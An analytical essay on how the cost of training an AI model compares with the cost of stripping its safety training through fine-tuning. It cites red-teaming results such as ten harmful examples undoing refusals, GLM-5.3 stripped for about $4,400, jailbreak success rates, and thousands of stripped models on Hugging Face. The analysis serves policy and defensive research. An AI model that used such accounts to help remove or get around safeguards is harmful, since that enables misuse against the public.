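# The cost of building an AI model compared with the cost of stripping its safeguards

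## Why compare the cost of building with the cost of stripping?

Building a large AI language model takes far more computing than removing its safety behavior afterwards. Training one can take more than a hundred GPU-years, or over a century of work for a single specialized AI chip. Stripping a finished model, so that it stops refusing harmful requests but keeps most of its ability, has taken less than an hour on one chip. The difference matters chiefly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Someone who wants to strip such a model can download it for free and needs computing only for the stripping.

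### How a model comes by its abilities and its refusals

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. The software that runs the network is mostly standard and free, so anyone with the weights effectively has the model. Training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that the developer feeds examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the output is wrong.

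The largest expense in building a model is the first stage, pretraining. The developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples, which for a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, chemistry, programming and much else. It will continue almost any text a user gives it, even if the continuation would help someone do harm.

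Developers then refine the base model in a stage called post-training. Much of this is fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on a small amount of data chosen for a particular purpose. In safety training, the developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline, or rewards it for answers that human raters prefer, until it refuses with some reliability. This costs little compared with pretraining. It changes when the model uses its abilities but adds very little to them, so a model that declines a dangerous chemistry question usually retains the knowledge needed to answer it.

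According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in ability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and post-training now takes a moderate amount of computation and a lot of labor. Post-training therefore accounts for part of the cost of building a modern model. But safety training is only a portion of post-training, and building a model still costs more than stripping its safeguards.

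Developers measure the computation used in training in FLOP or GPU-hours. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and a training run's compute is the total number of these operations. A GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) running for one hour. Ten thousand chips running for a month use about 7.3 million GPU-hours, or about 830 GPU-years. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

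Fine-tuning a model takes far less computation than building it because it uses far less text. As a rule of thumb, training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 10 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If a law firm later fine-tunes that model on 10 million tokens of its own letters to teach it the house style, the same rule gives 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a millionth as much.

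### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A company that keeps a model's weights private lets customers use the model only through an app or a programming interface, where it can add further safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, lists what the company can still do after launch: monitor usage, impose rate limits, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. It has none of these controls over a copy that someone has downloaded.

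A developer that keeps its model's weights private can shut the model off for everyone. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its Claude models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. As Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this. Hosting platforms can take down the model's page, which will stop many casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

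Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. They add that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after the weights are released. The model's safeguards then depend entirely on safety training, which further training can undo.

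NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, acknowledged in its 2024 report on open weights that people may get around the safeguards of closed models too. But the host of a closed model can respond if it notices, while the publisher of a downloadable model will often not learn that anything has happened.

People often call open-weight models "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can replicate the work. Stripping a model's safeguards requires only the weights.

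Developers still have good reasons to publish their models, and many of those reasons depend on cheap fine-tuning, which also makes safeguards cheap to strip. Small organizations can adapt a published model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes, and can run it on their own machines without sending private data elsewhere. Sometimes a model's refusals are the obstacle. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall describes how Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by an experimental OpenAI model in the summer of 2026. It first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyze some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Making every alteration expensive would burden all of these users, so ideally only harmful alterations would be expensive.

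### Where the comparison came from

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023; first circulated in 2022) reviews the existing ways of preventing harmful use and identifies a gap in each. Licenses bind only people who can be identified and sued. Users can delete a filter that comes with open code. Vetting applicants stops working once the weights leak, as happened with Llama, which Meta had given only to people who agreed to its terms but which still turned up on file-sharing networks. Henderson and colleagues concluded that safety planning should assume that a model's weights will eventually be available to everyone, and that the weights themselves need a last layer of defense.

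They proposed increasing the "compute, data, and talent" that a harmful adaptation requires until an adversary "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model", while keeping useful adaptations easy. They tested the idea on one small model and one narrow task. Their lasting contribution is the comparison with starting from scratch. An adversary who can get the same result by training a new model won't spend more than that to subvert an existing one, so the cost of training a new model limits how much protection any safeguard inside the weights can provide. Researchers can then try to measure how far the actual cost of subversion falls below that limit.

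The comparison had two limitations from the start. In Henderson and colleagues' paper, "from scratch" means training an untrained network for the particular harmful task, which may be a far smaller job than rebuilding the general-purpose model that the adversary downloaded. They also gave measures for data (how many examples an adversary needs) and compute (how long training takes), but not for talent, which they had named alongside them.

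In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) examined how the costs were changing. They noted that releasing a model already spares everyone else "the prohibitive expense of pretraining". Others then need to pay only for fine-tuning, and much well-intentioned research goes into lowering that cost. Their argument covers fine-tuning that gives a model new dangerous abilities as well as fine-tuning that strips its safeguards.

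Chan and colleagues distinguished two trends. One, which they called cost reduction, makes a given capability cheaper to reach through algorithms that need less arithmetic or memory and through cheaper training data. They argued that this raises hazard, by which they mean the severity and prevalence of sources of harm. Their reasoning is roughly that a small group's motives determine what it would gain from an attack, and cheaper fine-tuning leaves those motives unchanged but lowers the cost of the attack if a fine-tuned model can coach the group through steps it could not manage alone. Some groups that did not consider the attack worthwhile before will then do so. Cheap fine-tuning also helps defenders, for example in monitoring such groups or finding software flaws before attackers do, so Chan and colleagues had to argue that the net effect still favors the attacker.

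I think the step about defenders is the weakest part of the argument, and they conceded "substantial uncertainty" about how the balance between offense and defense changes as models improve.

The premise that AI models could help someone cause serious harm has also strengthened since 2023. Chan and colleagues said then that existing models did not seem to be much help with a chemical attack, and they meant their argument for later generations. By 2025, several developers were adding safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

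The other trend is cost sharing, in which volunteers pool their computers to train one model, or fine-tune separate copies and merge the results. Pooling can raise the total cost, though each participant's share may still be small. One method that Chan and colleagues cite took 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as a modern data center, over a network a hundred times slower. They worried more about oversight here than about any single attacker. More groups could produce models that need testing for dangerous abilities, the tests are expensive and imperfect, and a regulator would struggle to charge developers who may be anonymous.

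### Why a regulator might want the number

Much of what governments can do about AI affects the cost of building a model. Large training runs need many advanced chips, so a government can restrict who buys the chips or attach legal obligations to runs above a certain size. Henderson and colleagues noted early on, however, that the chip export controls the United States imposed in 2022 might restrict pretraining but would not necessarily restrict small-scale adaptation once a model's parameters were available.

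Supporters of chip controls make a similar distinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026) that withholding chips is the most direct way to keep authoritarian governments from building the most powerful models. He said this would help only indirectly against the misuse of models for cyber or biological attacks, by reducing the number of capable models beyond the reach of US law. He wanted to address that misuse through mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and he opposed a ban on open weights.

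Once a developer publishes a model, the build cost is no longer a barrier to anyone else, because the developer has already paid it. A regulator who makes training more expensive may well reduce the number of models that exist, but does not change the cost of misusing one that is already public. For that, the regulator has to look at the strip cost, and the ratio of build cost to strip cost indicates how much of the barrier a release removes. Another way around the barrier is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one and so needs much less compute than training from scratch would take. Amodei also wants a crackdown on distillation at industrial scale.

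The most obvious use for such a number is to work out who can misuse a model. A hobbyist can afford an hour on one chip, but Tse and colleagues caution that the largest open-weight models still take substantial compute and expertise to run and fine-tune. An attacker also needs more than money. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes adversaries by six attributes, including financial capacity, technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field and the time they are willing to spend.

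The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. That person made the harmful change, but may have spent a millionth of what the developer spent, and nearly all of the dangerous ability was already in the model they downloaded. It is debatable whether the law should take this difference in spending into account.

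The comparison also bears on whether to release a model at all, which a developer has to get right beforehand because it cannot take the weights back. The stakes rise as published models improve. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models trail those of the best closed ones by only four to seven months. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Hall interviewed, doubts that restraint by American developers would achieve much when malicious actors can get comparable models elsewhere. If he is right, the cost of stripping safeguards should be compared with what an attacker would pay to get the same ability from another source, which may be far less than the developer's training bill.

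## How is the ratio defined?

A model's cost ratio is the cost of building it divided by the cost of stripping its safeguards. For example, if a developer spends $5 million building a model and someone else can strip its safeguards for $5, the ratio is one million. The ratio depends on which expenses are counted in each cost, so two careful analysts could reach figures for the same model that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

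### Compute, data and expertise

Each of the three costs that Henderson and colleagues named (compute, data and talent) gives a different ratio. The compute ratio is the easiest to work out because both sides are measured in the same unit. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight for every token, so the number of weights cancels and the ratio is the number of tokens in the developer's training run divided by the number in the stripping run. If the developer trained on ten trillion tokens and the stripping run used ten million, the ratio is one million, whatever the model's size.

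The data ratio can differ from the compute ratio, because a fine-tuner can go over the same text repeatedly. Ten passes over one million tokens take as much compute as one pass over ten million but use a tenth of the data, so the compute ratio is still one million while the data ratio is ten million. Fine-tuning tokens may also cost more each, because someone may have to write or select the examples by hand, whereas developers gather most pretraining text in bulk. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is to an attacker.

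A ratio in dollars of compute leaves out expertise, which has no natural unit. One can count working hours or wages, but money does not always buy the skill. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical skill, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialized data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed that this attacker still lacked the expertise and compute to build a comparable model from scratch. Yet seven figures would pay for some final training runs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the official run of its V3 model at just under $5.6 million, according to heise online's *DeepSeek*. For an attacker with that budget, missing expertise may be the larger part of the barrier.

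*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) is a precedent for stating the compute used to modify a model as a share of its training compute. It reviewed ways to improve finished models, such as teaching them to use a web browser. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%, or ratios above 100 and above 10,000. Among the exceptions was training one model further on carefully cleaned scientific text, which took about 10%, a ratio of ten. Davidson and colleagues did not estimate human labor, so these ratios also cover only compute.

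### What to count as the build cost

The figures quoted for a developer's original spending often cover only the final training run. DeepSeek's $5.6 million, for example, is just under 2.8 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and the company cautioned that it leaves out earlier research and experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. Counting all of this spending would raise the build cost, and the ratio with it, by a factor of roughly four to ten. That probably overstates the cost of the released models, since some of the research will serve their successors.

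Dollar figures for the final run are rough. Denain and Wu divide the run's FLOP by the speed the chips actually reach to get GPU-hours, then multiply by the hourly rent. For pretraining, they assume the chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, a run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a model with 10 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, costs about $0.7 million to $3.4 million. A ratio of FLOP to FLOP avoids this uncertainty.

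The original spending is also fixed, while the cost of repeating the work falls over time. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, for about $43,000 in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, reports beating GPT-2's score on a set of standard tests for about $73. If altering GPT-2 cost a dollar, the ratio would be about 43,000 using the original spending and about 73 using the replacement cost.

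Estimates of how fast replacement costs fall for larger models vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency, all about three- to fourfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a much higher figure by tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of ability. If chip prices stay the same, replacing a model that required $100 million of compute two years ago would cost about $11 million today at a threefold yearly gain and about $28,000 at 60-fold. The higher rate presumably includes a good deal of borrowing from leading developers. Denain and Wu describe how followers skip much of the experimentation by learning from publications and rumors or by training on data from the leaders' models.

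The original spending is the right figure for measuring how much the developer invested. Replacement cost is better for measuring what a release gives outsiders, because without the release they would have to pay that much for an equivalent model.

If an equally capable open model is already available, the alternative to the new release costs only as much as stripping the old model's safeguards. If that costs $20 and stripping the new model costs $5, the ratio is four, regardless of what the two developers spent. Wallace and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models to see what risk its release would add.

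A model at the leading edge has no free substitute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the top open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If a developer published a model equal to today's best closed ones, attackers would no longer have to wait or pay to close that gap. The ratio would then be the price of closing the gap divided by the cost of stripping the published model's safeguards.

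### What to count as the strip cost

The lowest estimate of the cost of stripping safeguards counts only the compute for one successful run and leaves out the search for that run. For *TamperBench*, a standardized test of how well safeguards survive alteration, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a type of alteration and reported the most harmful result that met their conditions. At $5 a trial, 40 trials would cost $200, which would lower the ratio for the hypothetical $5 million model from one million to 25,000. Two weeks of an engineer's time at $100 an hour would add $8,000 and lower the ratio to about 600.

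A ratio that includes wages in the cost of stripping the safeguards must also include them in the cost of building the model. If salaries brought the developer's total to $10 million, the ratio would be about 1,200. Comparing only the computing costs of one with the full costs of the other gives a number that means very little.

The first person to work out a method pays for most of the search and the wages. Someone who repeats that work may pay for only one run. Someone who downloads an already stripped copy pays nothing for the stripping, so the ratio no longer has a finite value. The cost of stripping therefore depends on the knowledge and materials a person starts with. Casper and colleagues add that researchers measure the work involved in different ways, such as tokens, training steps, compute or effort, which makes their results hard to compare.

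### When a model counts as stripped

The strip cost also depends on how thoroughly the safeguards must be removed. A model that complies with half of all harmful requests may be cheaper to produce than one that complies with nearly all of them. Stripping can also damage a model's abilities so much that its compliance is worthless. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) therefore measure both safety and general ability. They point out that if only safety were measured, a developer could get a very durable safeguard by overwriting the weights with noise.

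Hossain and colleagues also limit how much the attacker can degrade the model. In their main results, they allow an alteration to lower the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by at most 10%. When they allowed a 20% drop, the harmfulness scores rose further. With no limit, some models scored as harmful although they had probably lost the skills that would make their help dangerous.

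A strip cost is usable only if it states a minimum compliance rate and a maximum loss of ability, for example "$5 to reach 90% compliance with no more than a 10% loss of ability". Relaxing either threshold can lower the strip cost but never raise it, so lenient thresholds tend to produce a larger ratio of build cost to strip cost.

Strictly, if stripping a model's safeguards makes it less capable, the build cost in the ratio should also be lower, because the attacker ends up with a weaker model than the one the developer trained. Davidson and colleagues express a gain in performance as the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same gain. They used this conversion only for improvements, but it would help with losses too. If a stripped model performs like one trained with half the compute, only half of the original compute belongs in the ratio.

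### Resistance as a number of training steps

Researchers who want safeguards to last often think in terms of the attacker's budget. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set this out formally. Their attacker fine-tunes a released model in steps, each a small update of the weights, until the computing budget runs out. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness and a threshold on it, the highest score that is still acceptable. They then define two grades of resistance:

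- **Strong resistance:** the model's score never passes the threshold, however many steps the attacker takes.
- **Weak resistance:** the score may pass the threshold, but only after at least a stated number of steps. The defender tries to make that number larger than the attacker can afford.

To count as "immunized" in their sense, a resistant model must also stay about as good at harmless tasks as it was before, which they call stability. The resistance must also generalize to harmful examples that the defender has never seen, since an attacker is unlikely to use the defender's own. An optional condition, trainability, is that harmless fine-tuning still works in about the usual number of steps. Without it, they expect strong pressure to undo the defense from people with no bad intentions.

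The cost ratio expresses the weak condition as a share of the original training compute. Let *t* be the number of steps it takes to pass the threshold, *c* the compute for one step, and *C* the compute of the original training. Stripping the safeguards takes *ct* compute, so the cost ratio is *ct*/*C*. The compute ratio is its inverse, *C*/*ct*.

Training the earlier model with 10 billion weights took 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If each step of an attack processes 10,000 tokens, one step takes 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. An attacker who removes the safeguard in 1,000 steps uses 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a millionth of the training compute, so the ratio is one million. If removing the safeguard were guaranteed to take at least 100,000 such steps, the ratio would be 10,000 or less.

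Strong resistance would mean an unlimited strip cost and a ratio of zero, but a defender does not need to go that far. At a ratio of one, training a model from scratch costs no more than stripping the safeguards from an existing one, which is the limit Henderson and colleagues described. Tamirisa and colleagues accordingly assume that no attacker will use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* likewise excludes anyone who can afford to train from scratch, and leaves controls on computing power to deal with them.

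The framework assumes the attacker has all the data needed and does not account for skill, so the equivalence holds only for the compute ratio. Skill can also change the step count. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied defenses that slow down later training. They proved that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore the speed against a broad class of these defenses, with overhead that grows only linearly with the size of the model. A step count measured with a naive attacker may therefore be far too high for an expert.

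### The same ratio at different prices

A share of the training cost also hides how much money is at stake. Compare the invented $5 million model with one that costs a thousand times as much to build and a thousand times as much to strip:

| Invented model | Build cost | Strip cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | $5 million | $5 | 1 million |
| Small model, after a repeated training run | $10 million | $5 | 2 million |
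| Large model | $5 billion | $5,000 | 1 million |

The small and large models have the same ratio, but the small one costs $5 to strip and the large one costs $5,000. Almost anyone can afford $5, while $5,000 would deter most people who are merely curious, though hardly a criminal group. If the small model's developer has to repeat a failed training run, the ratio doubles even though stripping is no easier.

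Absolute costs also matter when judging defenses. A safeguard that made stripping a hundred times more expensive would lower both ratios to 10,000, but stripping would cost $500 for the small model and $500,000 for the large one. For this reason, Casper and colleagues doubt that counting fine-tuning steps shows much about how well a defense works. They note that a model may resist thousands of steps, yet the attack may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

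The ratio measures how much of the cost barrier a release removes. With the replacement cost as the numerator, that share is 1 − 1/ratio, or 99% at a ratio of 100, 99.9% at 1,000 and 99.9999% at one million. Henderson and colleagues used the difference between the cost of starting from scratch and the cost of adapting the model. Dividing that difference by the cost of starting from scratch gives the same share. Once the ratio is in the hundreds, nearly all of the barrier is gone, so it matters little here whether the ratio is ten thousand or ten million.

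The ratio doesn't measure how likely or how severe the harm would be. A model that can only write poetry could have the same ratio as one that can guide someone through work on a dangerous virus. The ratio also leaves out how many people want to remove a model's safeguards. Many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do so, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the concern.

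Finding out who could misuse a particular model requires comparing the strip cost with an attacker's means. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* makes a similar comparison for the theft of research secrets, matching five levels of security to five levels of adversary capacity. The top level covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, with budgets of up to $1 billion. The difference between $5 and $5,000 is negligible to such an adversary and matters only to people near the bottom of the scale.

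An attacker also has to pay to run the stripped model. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) says, in discussing the search for software flaws, that open weights "do not eliminate cost". They replace access fees with spending on compute, engineering, maintenance and checking results. Security researcher Sella Nevo said in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that every 1,000 tokens a large model handles typically cost under half a cent in computing. At half a cent, a long conversation costs a few cents, but a fraud campaign that needs a billion tokens costs $5,000, a thousand times the cost of stripping the small model.

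Hard problems can cost far more per answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) mentions an OpenAI result on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, for which running the model alone reportedly cost $3,000. It also finds that the price of a given level of test performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, partly because open models that fit on a personal computer are so close behind. A hobbyist may therefore later be able to afford to run a model that only a well-equipped group can run at release, even if nobody finds a cheaper way to strip its safeguards.

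## What does stripping take, and who has to pay for it?

The best-known prices for stripping a model's safeguards date from 2023 and range from a few cents to a few hundred dollars, but the models involved are old and weak by current standards. A September 2026 figure for one of the strongest open-weight models available is a few thousand dollars. Most people who use a stripped model probably pay none of this cost, since they can download a copy that somebody else has altered.

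### Compute

In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues stripped the safeguards from Llama 2-Chat, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, on one GPU for less than $200. By 2024, stripping a model of a given size took even fewer GPU-hours, but the leading open-weight models had also grown much larger.

The most useful recent case is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, then examined the published model and concluded that it can build complete cyberattacks on its own and that Z.ai released it without meaningful safeguards (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), stripping the safeguards it did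 have took the researchers about 2,200 GPU-hours, worth roughly $4,400. The stripped model refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions.

It cost $4,400 to reach at least 88% compliance with no measured loss of scientific ability, which is close to a proper statement of the cost of stripping the safeguards. Science questions are only one kind of test, so the model may have become worse at other things.

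The price is at least 22 times what Lermen and colleagues paid, and extra arithmetic probably doesn't explain the increase. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights but uses only 40 billion per token, according to Nvidia figures in overfeed.news' *Z.ai Raises GLM 5.3 Prices on OpenRouter* (2026). Llama 2-Chat uses all 70 billion of its weights for every token, so GLM-5.3 needs less arithmetic per token. But the chips must hold all 753 billion of GLM-5.3's weights in memory, so someone has to pay for several chips at once, where one was enough in 2023.

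Inexperience seems to account for much of the rest. In a footnote that Vonk cites, the Anthropic researchers estimate that a team that had done this before would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. If they are right, nearly three quarters of what they spent themselves went toward working out what to do. They did not repeat the work to check the estimate.

Neither figure includes wages. At $100 an hour, an engineer's time would cost more than the computing after 44 hours of work on the first attempt ($4,400) or 12 hours on a repeat ($1,200).

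The hypothetical $5 million model costs about 1,100 times as much to build as to strip if stripping costs $4,400, and about 4,200 times as much if stripping costs $1,200. In both cases, releasing the model has removed nearly all of the cost barrier.

Some misuse doesn't require stripping. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and some of those techniques left the weights untouched. Someone who needs a model to comply only about two thirds of the time may therefore pay nothing for stripping. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, an evaluation of Z.ai's previous model by the US government's AI testing center, rated the safeguards as mixed. It found that they allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks, so someone using it for that purpose had little to strip.

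### Data and labor

Stripping needs very little data. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief for Stanford University by Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), summarizes their 2023 finding that ten harmful examples were enough to make two well-known models, one open and one closed, answer most harmful prompts. They altered the closed model through its provider's fine-tuning service, for a fee of less than $0.20.

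The open model in that experiment was a version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained on about two trillion tokens. If the ten examples averaged 500 tokens each, Meta used 400 million times as much data to train the model as the experiment used to strip its safeguards. The ten examples would total 5,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, so it would hardly matter if each token cost a thousand times as much to prepare as a token of ordinary web text.

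These results are old and come from old models, but in November 2026 Tse and colleagues still listed the finding among the reasons a developer should not count on safety training to survive a model's release. They added that an attacker may not even have to collect the examples. A lack of data is therefore unlikely to prevent anyone from stripping the safeguards of current models.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards too, though the Stanford brief describes the effect as smaller. In its example, a company adapts a model for a school app without realizing that this also removes safety measures. The company spends nothing extra to remove them, since it would have paid for the fine-tuning anyway. Strip cost doesn't cover such accidents because it measures what a deliberate attacker has to spend.

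The brief also calls for more research comparing what companies spend on putting safeguards into a model with what it costs to remove them. This ratio must be lower than the ratio of build cost to strip cost, because safety training is a small part of the build cost. It may be more relevant to a developer deciding how much to invest in safety training, because it shows how cheaply someone else can undo that investment. Developers seldom disclose what safety training costs them, so the ratio is hard to calculate.

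Human work can cost more than computing even in a very small project. In 2023, Zhan and colleagues used a provider's fine-tuning service to alter its closed model for under $245 in total, and writing the prompts cost more than the training. Doubling the price of computing would therefore have raised their total cost by less than half.

### Who has the skill?

Expertise is harder to price, so Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model by what they are able to do. They describe four tiers:

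- Ordinary users do not alter weights. They run models with existing software and rely on workarounds that others have published.
- Skilled developers can alter a model with publicly available software on a single machine, which may contain several chips.
- Professional teams have the engineers to retrain a whole model and build larger systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a model developer.

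Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because these models take so much compute and expertise to run and fine-tune. If they are right, a developer could worry less about hobbyists as its models grow, and the low costs measured for stripping safeguards from small models would be a poor guide to the cost for large ones.

GLM-5.3 is a fair but awkward test of this, since Z.ai both built the model and helped write the framework. The compute part of the claim is weak. A machine with eight chips would take about three days to use 600 GPU-hours and eleven or twelve to use 2,200. If the model fits in the machine's memory, a skilled developer in the second tier could afford this. A few thousand dollars is a serious expense for one person, but it is far less than a company that trains models has to spend.

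The evidence is less clear on how much skill stripping takes. Anthropic's researchers work for a leading developer and belong in the top tier, so what they spent reflects the cost for experts. They estimate that practice with this task would have saved them about $3,200. A competent programmer who had never worked on a model of this size might waste far more than that, or fail.

However, people outside the large laboratories do seem able to strip safeguards. Altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the release, according to Vonk. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the uploader of one stripped copy claims it refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests. That is within the range Anthropic measured for its own version, though the results are not strictly comparable because the uploader ran the test and chose the requests. We also can't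 tell from a username whether one person or a funded company did the work, but it would be surprising if everyone who posted such a copy had the resources of a model developer.

Both sides have an interest in the answer. Z.ai publishes its weights and benefits if people believe that large models are hard to misuse. Anthropic keeps its weights private and, as Vonk points out, gains commercially if people conclude that closed models are safer. But Anthropic's finding is easier to check than most, because anyone with the skill and a few thousand dollars can download the same weights and see whether the figure is about right.

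Tse and colleagues' argument is stronger when an attacker wants to do more than remove refusals. Wallace and colleagues tried to make OpenAI's gpt-oss models as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which meant teaching them new skills as well as getting them to comply. They assumed a seven-figure computing budget, more than 200 times what Anthropic spent on stripping GLM-5.3. The top tier may well be the only one that can add dangerous abilities to a very large model, but people with much less money can get access to the abilities the developer has already put there.

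Tse and colleagues write that the interaction between the tiers in their framework matters more than any single tier, because a professional team can strip a model and post the result for ordinary users to run. Those users then don't need the skill to strip the model themselves.

### One person pays and the rest download

Suppose someone spends $4,400 stripping a model and posts the result, and a thousand people download it for free. The uploader has paid the full cost, so the average of $4.40 per user isn't what anyone paid. Any further downloads will also be free.

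The uploader usually cannot charge for copies of the stripped model. That would normally discourage people from making one, but at these prices it does not discourage enough of them. Only one person in the world needs to have the skill and be willing to lose a few thousand dollars, whether out of conviction, for the sake of a reputation, or because they wanted the model for themselves anyway. If stripping cost a hundred times as much, fewer people would be willing to do it, but once one of them uploaded the result, everyone else could still get it for free.

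When researchers altered closed models for 20 cents or $245, however, the altered weights stayed on the provider's servers, so the researchers could not post them for others to download. The published cost of stripping was lower for these models than for GLM-5.3, but each new attacker would have to open an account, pay the fee and risk being noticed.

Many models with their safeguards stripped are available for free. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a scan in late November counted about 3.27 million public model pages on the platform, so the labeled models would be about 0.2% of the total. The 6,500 figure is a rough measure of the danger because it depends on how uploaders label their work, may include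 several copies of the same original, and does not distinguish a small model that can do little harm from one that can attack computer networks.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. But a stripped model may not have been made for any of those purposes, and the policy doesn't make clear when an unrestricted model is forbidden. In early October the platform took down a stripped model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. It left up other models by the same uploader, including another stripped copy of the same original, which users can get by accepting some conditions. It also left up models that other uploaders openly market for attacks. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that model and not the others.

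If the platform does go by an uploader's stated purpose, an uploader can get around its rule just by deleting a few words from the model's name and description and posting the same weights again. A rule against all stripped models would be harder to evade, but it would also affect people who use them for legitimate work.

The number of such people is disputed. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same affair, cites a developer of stripping software who says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can observe what people do with a model after they download it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, says security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate weaknesses. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the potential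 benefits do not outweigh the risks. The AI researcher Andrew Arditi would like a way for users to customize a model without removing nearly all of its restrictions.

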